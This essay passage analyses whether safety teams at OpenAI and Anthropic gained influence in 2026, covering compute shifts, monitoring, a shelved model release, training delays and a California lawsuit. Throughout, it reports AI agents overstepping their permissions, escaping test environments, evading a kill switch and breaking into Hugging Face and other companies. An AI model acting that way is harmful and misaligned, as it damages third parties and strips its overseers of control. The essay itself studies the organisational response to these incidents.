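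If one model is too dangerous to train without better monitoring, a lab can have good reason to use the chips on safer ones. But such a pause slows that model more than it slows the company. On 6 September, the day its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for the industry to slow down, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

### How much compute went to safety

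OpenAI says its new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that the company won't pass this cost on to customers. Separately, Chen told MIT Technology Review in September that OpenAI had shifted 5 to 10 per cent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work. Chen's figure is taken from HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*, an automated summary of a news article, so the wording may not be exact.

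Chen's figure would be large if it referred only to new safety research. Anthropic put its own safety research at about 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one week of July. But OpenAI may have counted the monitoring as safety work too. In that case the monitoring alone could explain the whole shift:

| Share of all compute that OpenAI monitors | Extra compute for monitoring (20% of that) |
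|---|---|
| 25% | 5% of all compute |
| 40% | 8% of all compute |
| 50% | 10% of all compute |

The shares in the first column are hypothetical. If between a quarter and a half of OpenAI's compute runs under the new system, Chen's statement could be true even if alignment researchers received no additional chips.

The shift would still matter. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face, and better monitoring might have caught the attack. But chips used to screen someone else's training run don't help an alignment researcher run a bigger experiment.

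Chen also didn't give the starting share. An increase of 5 percentage points would double safety's share at a company that started at 5 per cent, but would raise it by only a quarter at one that started at 20 per cent.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest example of safety staff affecting a launch came at the end of September, when OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns from the company's researchers. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

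This was an alignment problem. A model can be below every capability threshold in OpenAI's framework and still ignore its instructions. Here the company gave up a release date because of researchers' test results on the model's behaviour. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise, after its flattering GPT-4o update, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

The decision was also easier than it might have been, because customers who use an AI agent for real work want it to stay within its permissions, which gave safety and product staff the same reason to object. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. OpenAI's agents had also attacked another company two months before, and a second attack by a model on general release would have been much harder to explain. A stricter test of safety staff's influence would be a decision about a model that customers liked, rivals were about to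 match, and only alignment researchers worried about.

It is also unclear who made the decision. KTVU reported that researchers voiced concerns and the company halted the rollout. That fits equally well with a safety team that effectively had a veto and with an executive who heard the concerns and happened to agree. We also don't know how long OpenAI intended to hold the model back, so the release may only have been delayed.

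### Anthropic before and after

Anthropic's safety staff could delay a launch well before the incidents of 2026. In February 2025 they warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says rivals were about to release their own models and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Amodei, who called the decision to wait "painful", told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

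Anthropic also had accidents in 2026. On 30 July it announced that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude had broken into three organizations. In mid-August, when OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down.

Amodei changed his position within a month. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "fully addressing the risks requires even more prudence", and that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing harm could catch up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

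In his second essay, Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development but argues that the industry has to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic was postponing pre-training until January and moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already transferred (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*).

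Amodei called the transferred employees a substantial fraction of the technical staff, according to HeadTopics. That depends on how many of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees count as technical. If 2,000 do, 100 people are 5 per cent of them. Some of the transferred employees will also be fixing ordinary security holes or replacing software from outside suppliers, which protects the company regardless of how its models behave.

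The third measure is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Staff can still use it for security, alignment and safety as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Some summaries wrongly describe the measure as a delay to all internal use.

That exception could help safety researchers more than the two-week wait suggests, because during that time they can work with the company's best model while capability researchers have to use an older one. In most arguments about access, safety staff complain that they receive models late, whereas here they would get one first. But Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and his own company is trying out less than a quarter of that minimum.

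Six weeks is also a modest delay given how fast Anthropic is moving. METR, which examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that it was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, if the company lost six full weeks of a year, the remaining 46 would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier speed. This calculation exaggerates the loss, since research continues while pre-training is delayed. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

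Reports differ on what Anthropic has done about releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models but has continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Both can be true if the pause covers only models more capable than those already on sale.

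thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, but adds that circumstances sometimes force its hand in ways outsiders can't easily see. He also questions Amodei's promise to stop if the company ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out.

### Which changes are likely to last

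Nearly everything known about these changes comes from the companies that made them. METR's review of Anthropic was independent, but it measured the speed of development, not how many people or chips were assigned to safety.

| Change | Who reported it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Two weeks, now over |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run | OpenAI | Ended on 28 August |
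| Monitoring that adds about 20% to compute costs | OpenAI | As long as OpenAI keeps monitoring |
| 5–10% of compute moved to safety | Chen, in an interview | Not stated |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | The press, then OpenAI | Not stated |
| Staff moved to safety and security | Amodei | Not stated |
| Anthropic's training delay | Amodei | At least six weeks |
| 14-day wait before capability research | Amodei | An experiment that Anthropic may extend |

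Monitoring seems the most likely change to last. Once engineers have built it into the training system, someone has to decide to remove it, and would have to answer for that decision if another agent escaped. A transfer of staff can end without any announcement. For example, a pre-training engineer who spends three months on security might go back when the next big run begins in January.

### California's complaint

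On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. It accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and of missing or ignoring signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. It also asserts that OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

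No court has tested these allegations. The state makes them "based on information and belief", meaning it believes they are true but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. The count of 80 may be the strongest evidence, because it would be OpenAI's own admission, but it doesn't show how serious the events were. An agent opening a forbidden web page could count the same as one breaking into a hospital.

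Before California sued, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stricter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and significantly more spending on ways to intervene when a model misbehaves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. In these statements, OpenAI accepted that the safeguards had failed but did not say whether its culture was the reason.

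California's claim about OpenAI's priorities depends heavily on what the company knew. The state says OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws, while Pachocki has said that OpenAI underestimated what the model could do. Internal messages from the spring and early summer could show which account is closer to the truth. If engineers warned that the test environment was weak and managers went ahead to save time, the state's claim becomes much stronger. If nobody raised the problem, OpenAI may have been careless or ignorant without having chosen between safety and growth. The state might still win on other grounds, since its legal claims concern misleading statements and a danger to the public, and a judge could decide both without ruling on OpenAI's culture.

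David Robinson left OpenAI after more than three years. In an essay for The Atlantic, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues that the company fixes safety problems only when they appear. He mentions a more recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He points out that nuclear engineers and airlines build in backups so that one failure doesn't become a disaster. He thought about staying to fight for a different approach but found it next to impossible at the speed the company was moving.

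A company can fit Robinson's description even if its leaders care about safety. It would spend heavily on safety after each accident and little before the next one, and its safety staff would also gain influence mainly after accidents.

### Did safety teams gain power by coping with uncertainty?

After July, OpenAI urgently needed to know whether it could train and test its models without losing control of them. Strategic-contingencies theory predicts that whoever could answer that question would gain power.

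Some of the changes fit well with a response to the escape. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and Anthropic moved staff to those areas and to monitoring and safeguards. These groups could make another escape less likely. None of the announcements mentions extra resources for fairness research or for protecting users' mental health, which would have been surprising if the companies had simply come to value every kind of safety.

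Monitoring also made safety work more central to the workflow, because a training run that requires a monitor depends on the people who maintain the monitor. OpenAI has built a system that can halt research when a security concern arises. According to HeadTopics, Pachocki told Time that safety concerns now limit development as much as access to data-centre computing power does. If he is right, safety staff control one of the company's two main bottlenecks.

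The preparedness team fits the theory badly. In a simple version of the theory, the team should have grown after a cyberattack by the company's own agents, but within weeks OpenAI had at least divided responsibility for the team's subjects, including cyber risk, among existing teams. One possible explanation is that colleagues saw the evaluators as part of the problem, because the attack began in a test of offensive cyber skills, the kind of test that preparedness work involves. That is speculation, and neither the Financial Times's account nor OpenAI's gives it as a reason.

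Safety work can gain resources without safety departments gaining power. Many of the people Anthropic moved into safety work came from the teams that build its models, and they included senior technical leaders. If a well-known pre-training lead takes over a security project, the project gains an experienced engineer whom executives listen to, but the existing security manager may have less say. Anthropic could double its safety staff this way and still reduce the influence of its longest-serving safety people.

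The decisions mostly came from executives. Altman, Pachocki, Brockman and Amodei announced the pauses and delays, and only the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is reported to have started with researchers. Executives may well have acted on advice from their safety teams, which Hickson and colleagues would count as influence if the executives had nobody else to ask. But the public accounts make it hard to tell whether a safety team forced a decision or the chief executive had already made it.

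Anthropic's timing is also a problem for the theory. The company disclosed its own break-ins in July but did not postpone training until November, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He seems to have acted on a forecast of how quickly models were improving. The theory can be stretched to cover this case, since an expected danger is also an uncertainty, but it then depends on what a chief executive happens to expect.

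Meta and Google also had accidents. KTVU reports that Meta's Muse broke into another company on 5 August, but later that month PYMNTS was contrasting Meta's speed with OpenAI's caution. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. In the meantime, Google was planning to move its AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind. The four companies' different reactions suggest that accidents alone don't give safety teams power, although the accidents also differed in size and OpenAI's was by far the most public.

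### Regulators, share sales and staff

Fear of the authorities could explain some of the changes even if power did not shift inside the companies. California announced a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. OpenAI's pause came first, so the subpoena didn't cause it, but the company's lawyers could have foreseen one. The state was already making inquiries when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Officials had been involved in the release process even before the attack. Engadget reported that GPT-5.6 came out in July after the US government approved it.

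Plans to sell shares are harder to use as an explanation because they could lead a company to do either more safety work or less. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that both companies filed confidential paperwork earlier in 2026 to go public. A company preparing to do so might spend more on safety to reassure investors, or it might cut anything that looks like duplication. Constantin's original article reported that OpenAI described the changes to preparedness as streamlining before a share sale. The plans don't explain much until somebody can show which pressure was stronger.

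The dates help a little in judging Anthropic's motives. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing for the company's share sale, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word. The sale raised $81 billion, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November, when the company already had the money. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though other news may have moved them.

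Critics quoted by HeadTopics see a longer-term commercial motive, which is to bring in rules that large companies can afford but start-ups can't. Altman called for mandatory safeguards on the same day that Amodei published his proposals for legislation. Grande (2026) reports that both cited their own companies' voluntary pauses to support their case. A pause makes a call for regulation more believable. But new models bring in most of an AI company's revenue, according to Anthropic's prospectus, so withholding one is an expensive way to gain credibility.

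Employees may have had more influence than any of these outsiders. Staff signed the July letter about slowing AI development, and several people working on safety resigned from major labs. Altman then told a company-wide meeting in September that OpenAI could slow down, perhaps together with other labs. Researchers who can train a frontier model are hard to replace and have offers from rivals. If they care about safety, they can get it priority by threatening to leave, and the safety team may not need more authority. Amodei describes a similar effect in recruitment. He writes that when several candidates say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, the companies they turned down become much more interested in it.

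Executives may also have changed their minds. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports that Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that a week later Altman accepted that progress should be slower than it could be, and that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. In March he had handed responsibility for safety to someone else so that he could build data centres. He held the same job in September, and safety still reported into research, but his company's agents had attacked another firm in the meantime.
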